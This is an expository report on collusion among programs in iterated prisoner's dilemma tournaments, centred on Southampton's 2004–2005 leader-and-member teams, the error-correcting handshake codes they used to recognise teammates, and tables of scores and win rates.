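# Collusion among separately entered programs in repeated games: recognising teammates by their moves and sacrificing members for a leader

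## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a team can beat a better player

Collusion in a game tournament means that programs entered as separate competitors work together to help one of them win. The programs can usually communicate only through the game itself, so they recognise one another by their moves. Some of them then give points away so that a chosen one finishes first. The best-known cases come from contests in the repeated (or iterated) prisoner's dilemma, a simple game that biologists, social scientists and computer scientists use to study how selfish players come to cooperate. A group from the University of Southampton won such a contest in 2004 with one leading program and many others that supported it.

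In this report, a *team* is a set of entries that treat one another differently from outsiders. Its *leader* is the entry the others help to win, and a *member* is an entry that lets the leader exploit it. The literature also calls these two roles master and slave, Godfather and Hitman, or emperor and clone.

### The game and the tournament

In a single round two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The usual payoffs, in points, are these:

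| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **You defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting scores more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. But two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, add the standard second condition, 2R > T + S, which makes steady cooperation (3 a round) better than taking turns exploiting each other (2.5 a round on average). Both men, who are from Graz, entered teams of their own in 2004 and 2005.

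When the game is repeated, a player can respond in later rounds to a defection. Neither player knows which round is the last, and this matters because if both knew, they would both defect in it. The round before would then be the last one that counted, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

A round-robin tournament puts every program against every other, and the highest total score wins. In the version that Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, used for their experiments, a match lasts 200 rounds and each program also meets a copy of itself. (Rogers and his co-authors are the Southampton group.)

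The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the first famous tournament in 1980 and a second soon after. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, won both. The second win was more surprising because entrants now knew what they had to beat. *direct reciprocity*, a set of teaching notes, counts 62 submissions to the second tournament, many of them aimed specifically at tit-for-tat.

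Tit-for-tat did this without ever beating an opponent. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu, two researchers at Lille, explain in the French magazine Pour la Science that tit-for-tat never defects more often than its opponent has, so its best result in any match is a draw and its worst is a loss by five points. A program that always defects never loses a match. Yet in their round robin of twelve strategies, with 1,000 rounds a match, tit-for-tat came first with 30,890 points and always-defect came eleventh with 22,022. Axelrod's format also rewarded total points rather than matches won.

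No strategy does best against every opponent, and Delahaye and Mathieu give a short proof. The best reply to always-defect must defect in round one, because it can never make up the point it would lose by cooperating. But the best reply to a "grudger", which cooperates until its opponent first defects and then defects for ever, must cooperate in round one. A program's rank therefore depends on which others have entered. When Delahaye and Mathieu removed one strategy at a time from their field of twelve, tit-for-tat still won ten times, and a program that plays its opponent's majority move won the other two.

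Later work has produced better individual players. In the test field of eighteen strategies that Rogers and his co-authors used, tit-for-tat came fourth, with 2.647 points a round. The winner, Adaptive, scored 2.888 by keeping a running estimate of how likely its opponent was to defect. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies by machine against more than 170 opponents, and all the trained strategies won standard tournaments against that collection. These strategies all try to win by playing well against a given field, but an author who can enter many programs can also change the field.

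### What noise does to tit-for-tat

Noise is a small chance that a program plays the opposite of the move it chose, or that its opponent sees the opposite. It badly disrupts play between two tit-for-tat programs, which would otherwise cooperate for the whole match. Suppose Anna's program means to cooperate in round 10 but defects by accident. In round 11, Ben's program copies that defection, while Anna's copies Ben's last cooperation. In round 12 they swap. From then on, each program alternates between scoring 5 and 0, and neither can break the cycle.

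This continues until another accident. If that accident turns a defection into a cooperation, both programs cooperate again, but if it turns a cooperation into a defection, both keep defecting and earn 1 point a round. Over a long match all four combinations of moves come up equally often, so each program averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by flipping a coin. Rogers and colleagues likewise report that the scores of such a pair rapidly approach those of random play.

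They set the noise at 1 in 10, so a 200-round match contains about 40 slips. In their test field, noise lowered the top score from 2.888 to 2.410. Always-defect rose from fifteenth of eighteen to fifth, passing tit-for-tat. More forgiving programs handle accidents better. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, retaliates only after two defections in a row. But an opponent can exploit this forgiveness by defecting just rarely enough to avoid retaliation. Two programs that had recognised each other as teammates could ignore accidents altogether, so noise makes recognition more valuable, although it also makes it harder.

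### Why ranking by total score rewards sacrifice

Both players can do well in the prisoner's dilemma because it is not a zero-sum game, and tit-for-tat's victories depend on this. But only one entry can rank first, and for that purpose taking a point from a rival is worth as much as gaining one. Entrants who care only about first place therefore have a reason to harm rivals that a player who simply wanted points would not have.

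If ten entries each play the other nine once, in matches of 200 rounds without noise, and all reciprocate as tit-for-tat does, each entry scores 600 points per match and finishes with 5,400.

Now suppose one author owns three of the ten programs, a leader and two members. The leader plays tit-for-tat against the seven outsiders and defects on its members. The members cooperate with the leader and with each other, and defect on every outsider. The totals here exclude the handshake, the sequence of moves by which the programs recognise one another, and the opening round, before an outsider starts to retaliate. The leader scores 600 against each of the seven outsiders and 1,000 against each member, for a total of 6,200. An outsider scores 600 in each of seven matches (against six fellow outsiders and the leader) but only 200 against each member, for a total of 4,600.

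The middle column below shows a milder team, whose members sacrifice their own points to help the leader but reciprocate with everyone else. Slany and Kienreich call this an "empire during peace" and the harsher kind an "empire at war".

| Final score | No team | Members spare outsiders | Members defect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5,400 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| Each outsider | 5,400 | 5,400 | 4,600 |
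| Each member | 5,400 | 4,800 | 2,000 |
| Leader's margin over outsiders | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |

Each member of the harsher team thus adds 800 points to the leader's margin, or 4 a round. Half of that comes from the leader getting T = 5 instead of the R = 3 it would get against a reciprocating opponent, and half from its rivals getting P = 1 instead of 3. The general form follows from Slany and Kienreich's payoff formulas. If each program plays *n* matches, *m* of them against members, the leader earns R(*n* − *m*) + T*m* a round and an outsider earns R(*n* − *m*) + P*m*. The difference is (T − P)*m*, which does not depend on R or the size of the field.

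Their recalculation of the 2004 tournament gives the same 800-point advantage. They estimated the effect of adding another 100 members to their team, and each added member raises the leader's projected total by 1,000 points and every outsider's by 200. The projections come from interested parties, who believed that the organisers had wrongly cut their team down, and they leave out the points lost in the handshake. The arithmetic holds as long as outsiders soon stop cooperating with a program that keeps defecting on them. An outsider that never retaliates scores even less, 0 points a round.

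Differences in skill look small next to a margin of that size. If the leader in the example played outsiders badly, earning 2.5 points a round from them while they still took 3 from it, it would finish on 5,500, 900 ahead of every outsider. It would still narrowly win at 1.9 points a round. In the Southampton test field, the actual gap between Adaptive and tit-for-tat was 0.241 points a round, or about 870 points over eighteen matches of 200 rounds. One member would nearly make up that gap and two would easily exceed it, before subtracting the points lost in the handshake.

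Helping the leader lowers the members' scores and the combined total. A round in which the leader exploits a member yields 5 points to the pair, where mutual cooperation would have yielded 6, so the team loses one point to give the leader two more. Attacking outsiders is far more wasteful. In the table, it cuts each member's score from 4,800 to 2,000 and adds only 400 to the leader's margin. The three team entries average 3,400, well below the 4,600 of the outsiders they defeated, and the combined score of all ten programs drops from 54,000 to 42,400.

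The economist John Quiggin raised this point within days of the news about Southampton, in a comment on *Iterated PD* (2004), a Crooked Timber blog post about the result. He wrote that the claim that the team had "won" depended on a tournament-style payoff, since the average score of its entries was apparently low. That is correct, but the win was still valid because the rules ranked single entries and the team's leader came first. Such a win is, however, limited as evidence of good play. If the prize had gone to the author whose entries had the best average score, the sensible number of sacrificial members would have been zero.

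### Two earlier teams

Group strategies predate the contests that made them famous. Slany entered a team called CosaNostra in a competition that Thomas Grechenig organised in 1988, and he and Kienreich describe it as the first such strategy they know of. The evidence is Slany's own footnote, which gives no score, so it supports a date for the idea but shows little about how well it worked.

Delahaye and Mathieu published a master-with-slaves design in 1993, which Rogers and colleagues summarise. Delahaye and Mathieu's game let a player quit a match permanently at any time, after which both players received 2 points for every remaining round. Compere (1998), in a student thesis on variants of the dilemma, explains that this number has to lie between the 1 point for mutual defection and the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Otherwise players would have no reason to quit, or no reason to stay.

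The slaves defected for the first fifty rounds of every match and cooperated unconditionally after that. Most opponents sensibly quit, because a slave looked like a program that always defects. The master stayed at least until round fifty to test whether its opponent was a slave, and if it was, defected for the rest of the match. In a 200-round match, for example, a master that defected throughout would earn 50 points in the first fifty rounds and 750 in the remainder, 800 altogether, while an outsider that left almost at once would earn about 400. After fifty rounds the master would be 50 points behind where quitting would have put it, and it would make up the difference within seventeen more rounds. Delahaye and Mathieu found that the slaves did badly and that the master consistently won.

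This design had no real handshake, because the slaves played the same fixed sequence against everyone and never checked who their opponent was. The master's only advantage was that it was built to wait for the reward. Any outsider that sat through the fifty defections could have had the same reward, which makes the design vulnerable to an *impostor*, an outsider that collects the favours meant for the team. The opt-out also gave rivals some protection, since they fell from 3 points a round to 2 rather than 1. Once the fifty rounds were over, each slave therefore added 3 points a round to the master's lead, compared with 4 in the ordinary game. Later teams played without an opt-out and needed a way for members to tell a leader from a stranger.

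### Who owns the losers

In both of these early cases, the same people designed the winner and the losers. This makes sacrifice easiest, because an author with many entries loses nothing by ruining most of them, and no other author is harmed when a member's score drops from 5,400 points to 2,000. The evidence about such teams is also fairly good, since their designers have described the programs and in some cases printed the code, and their intentions are clear.

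Separate authors who make a *pact*, an agreement outside the game about how their programs will treat one another, are in a harder position than a single author. Whoever supplies a member needs a reason to give up a real chance of winning, and any party can break the agreement once the programs are running. Moves alone seldom prove that a promise existed, so the evidence has to come from what the authors wrote to each other or later admitted. A pact can also be hard to distinguish from the work of a single author. Slany and Kienreich remark that Slany teaches 750 computer science students a year, all of whom could in theory be enticed to take part. This would be a pact if each student wrote a program and agreed to help, but Slany would be the only author if the students merely submitted Slany's code.

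Separate agents may also have no pact. Nobody has declared an intention in this case, and apparent teamwork may be an accident of how two programs react to each other. Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-ranked entries in a 2005 league of feeding points to the winner, but later concluded that this suspicion was most likely mistaken. To show collusion between such agents, one has to know whether they were evolved, trained or separately designed, and rule out a common plan. One also has to explain why an agent that gains only from its own score would sacrifice points for a leader. The (T − P)*m* formula doesn't explain this, because it only gives the leader's gain from members it already has. A tournament win by a single author's team doesn't show whether independent agents would ever become members.

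## Southampton's team, 2004 and 2005: recognising a teammate by its opening moves

The Southampton programs used a handshake in the opening moves of every match to identify their opponent before deciding how to treat it, which the slaves in Delahaye and Mathieu's design did not do. The University of Southampton (2004) announced the win on 7 October and credited it to Nick Jennings, Alex Rogers, Gopal Ramchurn, Raj Dash and Krishnen Vytelingum. The team had borrowed from coding theory, the study of how to send messages reliably over lines that corrupt them. According to Jennings, the handshake took five to ten moves (Grossman, 2004, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wired). *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006) is a book chapter that describes the design and was later expanded into the 2007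 journal article.

### The handshake and what follows it

Each program on the team opens with a code word, a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that it plays whatever its opponent does. The leader has one code word and the members share another. Every program stores both and, after the opening, compares its opponent's moves with them. The result determines how it plays the rest of the match.

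| The opponent's opening matches | The leader then | A member then |
|---|---|---|
| the members' word | always defects | always cooperates |
| the leader's word | always cooperates | always cooperates |
| neither word | cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat | always defects |

So a member defects against outsiders and cooperates with teammates, including a leader that defects against it in every round. The leader needs an instruction for what to do when an opponent plays the leader's own code word, because the tournament also pairs each program with a copy of itself.

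Against outsiders the leader has to earn a normal score, but any defection in the handshake's code word provokes retaliation. The two cooperative moves that follow can restore cooperation. If the code word ends in a defection against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat copies that defection in the next round while the leader cooperates. In the round after that, the leader cooperates again and tit-for-tat copies its first cooperation, so both cooperate from then on. If the leader had switched to tit-for-tat after a single cooperation, the two programs would have fallen into the same alternating retaliation that noise causes. The two moves fail against a grudger, which defects for the rest of the match once its opponent has defected.

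Grossman wrote that a Southampton program immediately defected on any outsider it identified, but in the published design only the members do this. A leader that did the same would have earned about 200 points instead of 600 from each of the seven outsiders in the earlier ten-program example. Rogers and colleagues chose tit-for-tat for the leader even though several programs in the Southampton test field beat it. They picked it because it is well understood and hard to exploit, and because they wanted to measure what the team contributed rather than build the strongest possible leader.

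Once two members have recognised each other, neither retaliates when the other defects by accident. At a noise level of 1 in 10, they therefore average 2.89 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat programs. Rogers and colleagues first described a version with no leader, in which members cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders. They compared it to kin selection, where animals behave altruistically towards those they recognise as relatives.

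The team acknowledges that a single code word would have been enough for recognition, but it used two as a precaution, one for the leader and one for the members. A member lets the leader defect against it indefinitely, so it would let any outsider that opened with the leader's word do the same. If the leader and members shared a word, an outsider could learn it from any match against a member, but with separate words those matches reveal only the members' word.

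### How long the code word should be

To find the best code-word length, Rogers and colleagues entered teams of two to five programs, each with one leader, against their eighteen test strategies. They tried words of 1 to 16 moves, assigned them at random and averaged the results over 1,000 tournaments. To measure the leader's success, they divided its total score by that of the ordinary tit-for-tat entry in the same tournament. Because the leader plays tit-for-tat against outsiders, a ratio above 1 shows roughly what it gained from its team. In a further experiment, they kept the team at five, varied the number of outsiders from 6 to 30 and averaged the results over 10,000 tournaments.

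The leader did best with a code word of about 7 moves when there was no noise, and 3 moves when the noise rate was 1 in 10. These lengths did not change with the size of the team or the field.

The handshake's length matters partly because signalling uses up rounds. Until the handshake ends, the leader cannot exploit a member and the members cannot punish outsiders. Seven moves take up 3.5% of a 200-round match. In the experiments without noise, the leader's advantage fell roughly in a straight line as the handshake grew longer than seven moves. Signalling would take up a larger share of a shorter match, so the optimum of 7 applies to matches of about 200 rounds.

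Very short words have a different drawback, which is that outsiders play them by accident. There are 2^L possible openings of L moves, and two of them belong to the team. Averaged over all choices of code word, the chance of correctly telling an outsider from a teammate is therefore

1 − 2/2^L

The chance that a random opening matches neither of the team's two words is zero when the words are one move long, because one must be C and the other D. With three moves, the team uses two of the eight possible openings, so the chance is 6/8, or 0.750. Each additional move halves the number of false matches, which is why performance dropped so steeply when the word was shorter than seven moves.

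Noise then penalises long words, because each extra move is another chance for a slip. If γ (gamma) is the probability that a program plays the opposite of what it intended, it gets through L moves without a slip with probability (1 − γ)^L. For two teammates to recognise each other, both have to manage this, so the chance of mutual recognition is

(1 − γ)^(2L)

For L = 3 and γ = 0.1, the probability that both teammates recognise each other is 0.9⁶, or about 0.531. In nearly half of all meetings between teammates, at least one would fail to recognise the other. The next table applies both formulas to several lengths.

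| Moves in the code word | Chance of telling an outsider from a teammate | Chance of mutual recognition, noise 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.430 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.122 |

Going from two moves to three removes 25 false matches in every hundred, but going from six to seven removes fewer than two. Every extra move also cuts the chance of mutual recognition by 19%. Without noise, teammates always recognise each other, so the team can use the longer word. Neither formula contains the size of the team or the field, which fits the finding that the best length did not depend on either.

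The frequencies measured in the simulated matches agreed closely with both formulas. Rogers and colleagues also fitted a curve to the leader's results, with one term each for the rounds spent signalling, false matches and noise. They chose the terms' weights to fit the data, so the good fit shows that these three factors can account for the shape of the results, but the curve did not predict the best length in advance.

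The leader's code word needs more protection from noise than the member's, because a slip in it loses the leader more points. If a slip spoils the member's word, the leader takes the member for an outsider and plays tit-for-tat, while the member, which has recognised the leader, cooperates. The leader then gets about 3 points a round instead of 5. If a slip spoils the leader's word, the member takes the leader for an outsider and starts to defect, and the leader also defects because it has recognised the member. Both then get about 1 point a round, unless the leader detects that the member isn't cooperating and changes its play.

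### Codes that survive accidents

An error-correcting code adds extra moves to a message so that the receiver can work out what the sender meant even if some moves go wrong. MacKay explains the idea in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, using the same noise level of 1 in 10. The simplest method is to repeat everything three times and take a majority vote. A program signals D by playing DDD, and a teammate that sees DCD still reads it as D. The teammate misreads the signal only if at least two of the three moves go wrong, so repetition cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3% but makes the message three times as long.

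The (7,4) Hamming code needs fewer extra moves. It takes a code word of four moves and adds three check moves, chosen so that each of three overlapping groups contains an even number of cooperations. In one of MacKay's examples, with his ones written as C and his zeros as D, the word CDDD becomes the seven-move message CDDDCDC. Now suppose an accident turns the second move into a cooperation, so that the teammate sees CCDDCDC. It counts the cooperations in each group:

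| Moves in the group | What the teammate sees | Number of cooperations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | C, C, D, C | 3 (odd) |
| 2, 3, 4 and 6 | C, D, D, D | 1 (odd) |
| 1, 3, 4 and 7 | C, D, D, C | 2 (even) |

The slip is in both of the first two groups, which are odd, but not in the last, which is even. Only move 2 fits, so the teammate reverses it and recovers the original message. This method can correct a slip in any one of the seven moves, including the check moves, because any two of the code's sixteen messages differ in at least three places. A message with one slip is therefore still closer to its original than to any other. If a message has two slips, the teammate recovers the wrong message.

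There are 128 possible openings of seven moves. Each of the sixteen messages can arrive intact or with one of seven single slips, which accounts for all 128. The team's programs will therefore read any outsider's opening as one of the sixteen messages, two of which are the team's. The chance of telling an outsider from a teammate is 1 − 2/16, or 0.875, lower than the 0.984 of an ordinary seven-move word. But a message now gets through if it has no slips or one, which happens 85% of the time. The chance that both teammates' messages get through is 0.723, compared with 0.229 for an ordinary word of the same length.

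Rogers and colleagues also tried two Hamming messages played one after the other, which carry an eight-move word in fourteen moves. This almost eliminates false matches, with a 0.992 chance of telling an outsider from a teammate. But two teammates now have four blocks between them that all have to get through, and the chance of mutual recognition drops back to about 0.52. (Their table gives 0.527, although their formula gives 0.523.)

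The best of their codes was the [15,5] Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem (BCH) code, which spreads a five-move word over fifteen moves and can correct up to three slips. Tretter (1967), in the NASA tutorial *Introduction to Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem Codes*, traces the family, which includes the Hamming codes, to Hocquenghem in 1959 and independently to Bose and Chaudhuri in 1960. Any two messages in the [15,5] code differ in at least seven places, so a message with three slips is still closest to its original. At a noise level of 1 in 10, a fifteen-move message has 1.5 slips on average and no more than three about 94% of the time. The chance that two teammates recognise each other is 0.892, and the chance of telling an outsider from a teammate is 1 − 2/32, or 0.937.

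Other ways of using fifteen moves would have done worse at recognition. Playing a five-move word three times and taking majority votes gives the same protection against false matches, but teammates would recognise each other with a probability of only 0.753. A related BCH code carries a seven-move word in fifteen moves and corrects two slips. By the same formulas, it would tell outsiders apart with probability 0.984, but teammates would recognise each other only two times in three. A five-move word already makes false matches rare, so it makes sense to use the other ten moves for correction.

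### Why a longer message can still pay

The BCH handshake takes twelve more rounds than the plain three-move word, or 6% of the match, and is more than twice as long as the best word for matches without noise. The extra length is worthwhile because a failed handshake can waste the whole match. Multiplying the chance of mutual recognition by the number of rounds left after the handshake gives a rough estimate of the average rounds of successful teamwork per match, which is 165 for the BCH code and 105 for the plain word.

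Rogers and colleagues confirmed the advantage by rerunning the tournament with each code, 1,000 times for each team size. The lower half of this table gives the leader's score as a multiple of tit-for-tat's.

| | Plain three-move word | Hamming, one block | Hamming, two blocks | BCH [15,5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in the handshake | 3 | 7 | 14 | 15 |
| Chance of telling an outsider from a teammate | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.992 | 0.937 |
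| Chance of mutual recognition | 0.531 | 0.723 | 0.527 | 0.892 |
| Leader's relative score, team of 2 | 1.043 | 1.055 | 1.044 | 1.062 |
| Team of 3 | 1.079 | 1.101 | 1.083 | 1.120 |
| Team of 4 | 1.112 | 1.145 | 1.121 | 1.173 |
| Team of 5 | 1.141 | 1.184 | 1.159 | 1.221 |

When four members supported the leader, it scored 22% more than tit-for-tat with the BCH code and 14% more with the plain word. The 22% is very close to the best result for a team of five in a tournament without noise, so the code undid most of the harm that noise does to a team. Team size still mattered more than the code, since a team of four using the plain word did better than a team of two using the BCH code.

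In a team of five, the leader did better with the two-block Hamming code than with the plain word, at 1.159 against 1.141, even though the code takes eleven more rounds and gives teammates no better chance of recognising each other. The likely reason is that members using the code seldom mistake outsiders for teammates. Members using the plain word make that mistake in a quarter of their matches with outsiders, and then cooperate with programs they should defect against.

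The leader could have a ratio above 1 without winning, since tit-for-tat finished only sixth among the eighteen test strategies under noise. With only one member to help it, the leader using the BCH code still finished just behind one of these strategies. The ratio also combines two effects, because the members raise the leader's score and lower tit-for-tat's. The test field contained no rival teams or impostors, so these results show how well the codes cope with noise, but not how well they cope with opponents who are looking for the codes.

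In 2004 Southampton used the one-block Hamming code, whose seven moves fit the description Jennings gave Wired, and in 2005 it used the BCH code. Its leader won the noisy tournament both times. Rogers and colleagues credit the code for the 2005 win, noting that other teams did much worse with noise than without it that year. This is reasonable evidence, but the teams also differed in size and in how they played, and nobody reran the contest without the BCH code.

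### Choosing the words and keeping impostors out

The experiments averaged over all possible code words, but the team had to pick two for a real contest. In the 2006 chapter, Rogers and colleagues explain that the choice doesn't affect how often teammates recognise each other, which depends only on the code. It does affect how often outsiders are mistaken for teammates, because outsiders do not open at random. A word made up entirely of cooperations would be a poor signal, since tit-for-tat and every other program that starts by cooperating and defects only in retaliation would match it. The best words differ in as many places as possible from what outsiders are likely to play, so that a few slips won't turn an outsider's opening into the team's.

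Finding such words is awkward because many outsiders react to the handshake. If members opened with DCD, tit-for-tat would answer with CDC, because it cooperates first and then copies the member's first two moves. If CDC were also the leader's word, members would mistake every tit-for-tat program for their leader. The group did not know who else would enter, so they tested every possible pair of words against their eighteen strategies and chose the pair that most often identified opponents correctly.

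The Southampton designers did not try to pick words that would also earn the leader points during the handshake, because this would have taken far more computing time for what they judged to be a small gain. Choosing words for points can also make the leader harder to recognise. The leader would score most in the opening if its own word were all defections and the members' word all cooperations, but then members would mistake every program that always defects for the leader. People designed all of these codes, whereas Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, later had learning programs work out their own signals.

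Even with good words, members sometimes mistook an outsider for a teammate, so the competition entries kept checking after the handshake. If a supposed teammate then defected more often than noise would explain, the member treated it as an outsider and defected to protect itself. An outsider that copied the members' word therefore could not exploit them, but if it cooperated after opening with the word, it would get about 3 points a round from each member instead of 1.

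The check cannot work in the same way for the leader's word, because members expect the leader to defect on them. An impostor that opens with the leader's word and then always defects looks exactly like the leader, so it would collect about 5 points a round from every member, as the leader does. The leader would then gain no advantage over the impostor from its games against members.

Rogers and colleagues considered it very unlikely that an outsider would exploit the leader's opening moves, because each pair of programs meets only once. An outsider may play dozens of members, but in those matches it sees only the members' opening. It sees the leader's opening in a single match, where nothing identifies the opponent as a leader. To use that opening, the outsider would have to remember it in later matches against members and have some reason to think that playing it would raise its score.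 A program that starts each match afresh cannot do this.

Noise would give little extra protection against a program that did remember. Suppose it copied the fifteen moves of the BCH handshake, including any slips, then made slips of its own when playing them back. Each move would have an 18% chance of differing from the true message. But the code allows up to three errors, so that teammates can recognise one another despite noise. Members would therefore still accept the copy as their leader's about 72% of the time. The design relies on outsiders not knowing the leader's handshake, and it has no defence against an author who learns it before the contest from a leaked program or a team member.

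A member program could also use the code against the leader, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), a blog post written a week after the announcement. He admired the use of error-correcting codes but observed that a member has no incentive to go along with the arrangement. A variant that used the code to recognise leaders, always defected on them and played tit-for-tat with everyone else should score higher than an ordinary member. It would get 1 point a round instead of 0 against the leader, and 3 instead of 1 against an outsider that reciprocates. A handshake shows that a program has the members' codeword, but whether the program then lets the leader exploit it depends on who wrote it. This was not a problem for Southampton, because the same group had written every program on the team.

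## Southampton's leader and members, and what the sacrifice won

### How many programs Southampton entered, and by how much it won

The 2004 rules set no limit on the number of programs an author could submit. Rogers and colleagues entered four teams of 28, or 112 of the 223 programs in the competition. The teams combined two designs of leader with two designs of member. Grossman, who interviewed Jennings, reported only 60 programs in a news article, and Agoraphilia's blog post *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) repeated that figure five days later. The count of 112 is better supported, because it comes from the people who submitted the programs. Slany and Kienreich, who competed against them, also counted 112 in the results. They noticed that 112 is the smallest possible majority of 223, but later decided that this might be a coincidence.

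In the league without noise, Southampton took the first three places.

| Place | Program | Entered by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | the organisers | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Graz | 100,604 |

The winner scored 16% more than GRIM (another name for the grudger). Slany and Kienreich argue that GRIM owed its high place to Southampton, because it stops cooperating with an opponent after one defection and so loses very little to members that always defect. They also dispute the order of fourth and fifth place, because GRIM played 0.92% more games than their own program. Correcting for that would put theirs ahead with about 101,530 points, still 15,500 behind the winner.

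Slany and Kienreich were not sure that all 112 programs worked as one group, and the winning score shows that they did not all sacrifice points to the winner. If matches averaged 200 rounds, a leader that exploited all 108 members would have earned up to 108,000 points from them. That would leave only about 9,000 points from its other 115 matches, or 79 a match, but any program can guarantee itself 200 a match by always defecting. The points lost in the handshake are far too few to explain the difference. The winner must have exploited only some of the members, most likely the 27 in its own team.

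With noise, the winner was the Southampton leader that played tit-for-tat against outsiders, and it scored 13% more than the best competing program.

For 2005 the organisers allowed each institution 20 programs, and Southampton entered one team of 20. Its leader won the noisy league again, by 5% averaged over five runs, while the Graz team won the league without noise. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) gives the scores from the noisy league, in which Au had competed. The league had 165 programs, including eight from the organisers, and 29 of the 36 participants had submitted only one. Southampton's leader averaged 433.8 points a match, and the leader of Jia-wei Li's team came second with 414.1. Au's best program, DBSz, came third with 408.0 and had no members sacrificing points for it. It was designed to learn each opponent's strategy during the match and to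 disregard moves that looked like accidents.

These scores only partly support the Southampton group's claim that rival teams did badly in the noisy league. Graz's leader did not make the top 25, but Li's came second.

Au also tested how much the leaders depended on their members by removing equal numbers of members from the Southampton, Graz and Li teams and recalculating everyone's average. For each number removed, he repeated this with a hundred random choices of members. DBSz overtook Li's leader once each team had lost three members, and Southampton's once each had lost nine. Southampton's leader therefore needed about eleven of its nineteen members to win. Au had an interest in the answer, but the method is sound because the result of a match does not depend on who else has entered. When he removed his own other programs instead, most of the remaining scores fell, so his entries had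 been raising them.

Jennings told Wired that Southampton had entered far too many programs in 2004 and would have won with around 20. The 2005 contest came close to testing his claim, and he was right about the noisy league.

### Leader, members and rivals in controlled tournaments

The field and the teams differed between competitions, so the results cannot show how much difference the number of members makes. Rogers and colleagues measured this by adding teams of two to five programs to their eighteen test strategies. The team used the BCH code, and the noise was 1 in 10. The scores below are points per round, averaged over 1,000 tournaments. In all four cases the best rival was Gradual, which answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on.

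| Programs in the team | Leader | Each member | Gradual | Tit-for-tat | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.219 | 2.347 | 2.207 | 2.282 |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.246 | 2.298 | 2.168 | 2.306 |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.27 | 2.256 | 2.133 | 2.330 |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.29 | 2.218 | 2.103 | 2.349 |

With one member, the leader and Gradual scored practically the same, since each average has a standard error of 0.002. Every further member raised the leader's score and lowered Gradual's. With four members, Gradual scored 8% less than the 2.410 it had averaged when the eighteen strategies played without a team, and the leader finished 16% ahead of Gradual.

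A program that leads on average can still lose a single tournament, because chance can decide a close one. Rogers and colleagues therefore ran 500 tournaments for each combination of team size and noise level, and counted how often a program from the team came first.

| Noise | Team of 2 | Team of 3 | Team of 4 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% | 83% | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 43% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
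| 1 in 10 | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 3 in 20 | 44% | 79% | 91% | 93% |
| 1 in 5 | 36% | 69% | 87% | 93% |

Without noise, one member was never enough for the team to win. A member can add at most 4 points a round to the leader's score in one match out of twenty, or 0.20 a round overall, and tit-for-tat trailed the best test strategy by slightly more than that. Two members should have comfortably made up the difference, but the team won only 36% of the time, probably because its fifteen-move opening uses up rounds and permanently loses the cooperation of programs like the grudger.

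A little noise helped the team a great deal, because it disrupted the rivals' cooperation while barely affecting the handshake. The formula for the BCH code gives two teammates a 99% chance of recognising each other when the noise is 1 in 20, but only 42% when it is 1 in 5, which fits the decline in the lower half of the table. Heavy noise hurt larger teams less, since a leader with four members can fail to recognise one or two of them and still win.

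A sentence in the article's text contradicts this table. Rogers and colleagues write that "just two team members" win 3.4% of tournaments without noise and 70.2% when the noise is 1 in 5, but the table gives 0% and 36% for a team of two. The table is more reliable. The sentence's figures match the row for teams of three in an earlier version of the table, which Rogers and colleagues printed in the 2006 chapter. They apparently meant a leader with two members, and left the sentence unchanged when they replaced the old results with new ones.

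The two versions of the table also differ by more than chance can explain, so something in the set-up must have changed between them. At a noise level of 1 in 10, a team of two won 22.4% of tournaments in the chapter and 48% in the article. Without noise, a team of three won 3.4% in the chapter and 36% in the article. The win rates for teams of two and three are therefore less reliable than those for teams of four and five, which are at least 83% in both versions.

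### Why members do well when there is noise

Grossman described the 2004 table as having Southampton programs in the top three places and "a load of utter failures at the bottom". In the controlled tournaments with noise, by contrast, all the members of a team of four or five ranked directly below their leader and ahead of every outsider.

The difference comes from the payoffs. The next table gives the first-named program's average score in each pairing after the handshake, assuming teammates have recognised each other. The noisy column follows from the payoffs and a 1 in 10 chance that each move goes wrong.

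| Points a round | No noise | Noise 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 |
| Member against member | 3 | 2.89 |
| Member against tit-for-tat | 1 | 1.60 |
| Tit-for-tat against member | 1 | 1.20 |
| Member against leader | 0 | 0.41 |

Without noise, as in the earlier ten-program example, a member scores nothing against its leader and gives up 2 points a round against every outsider that reciprocates, so it finishes at the bottom.

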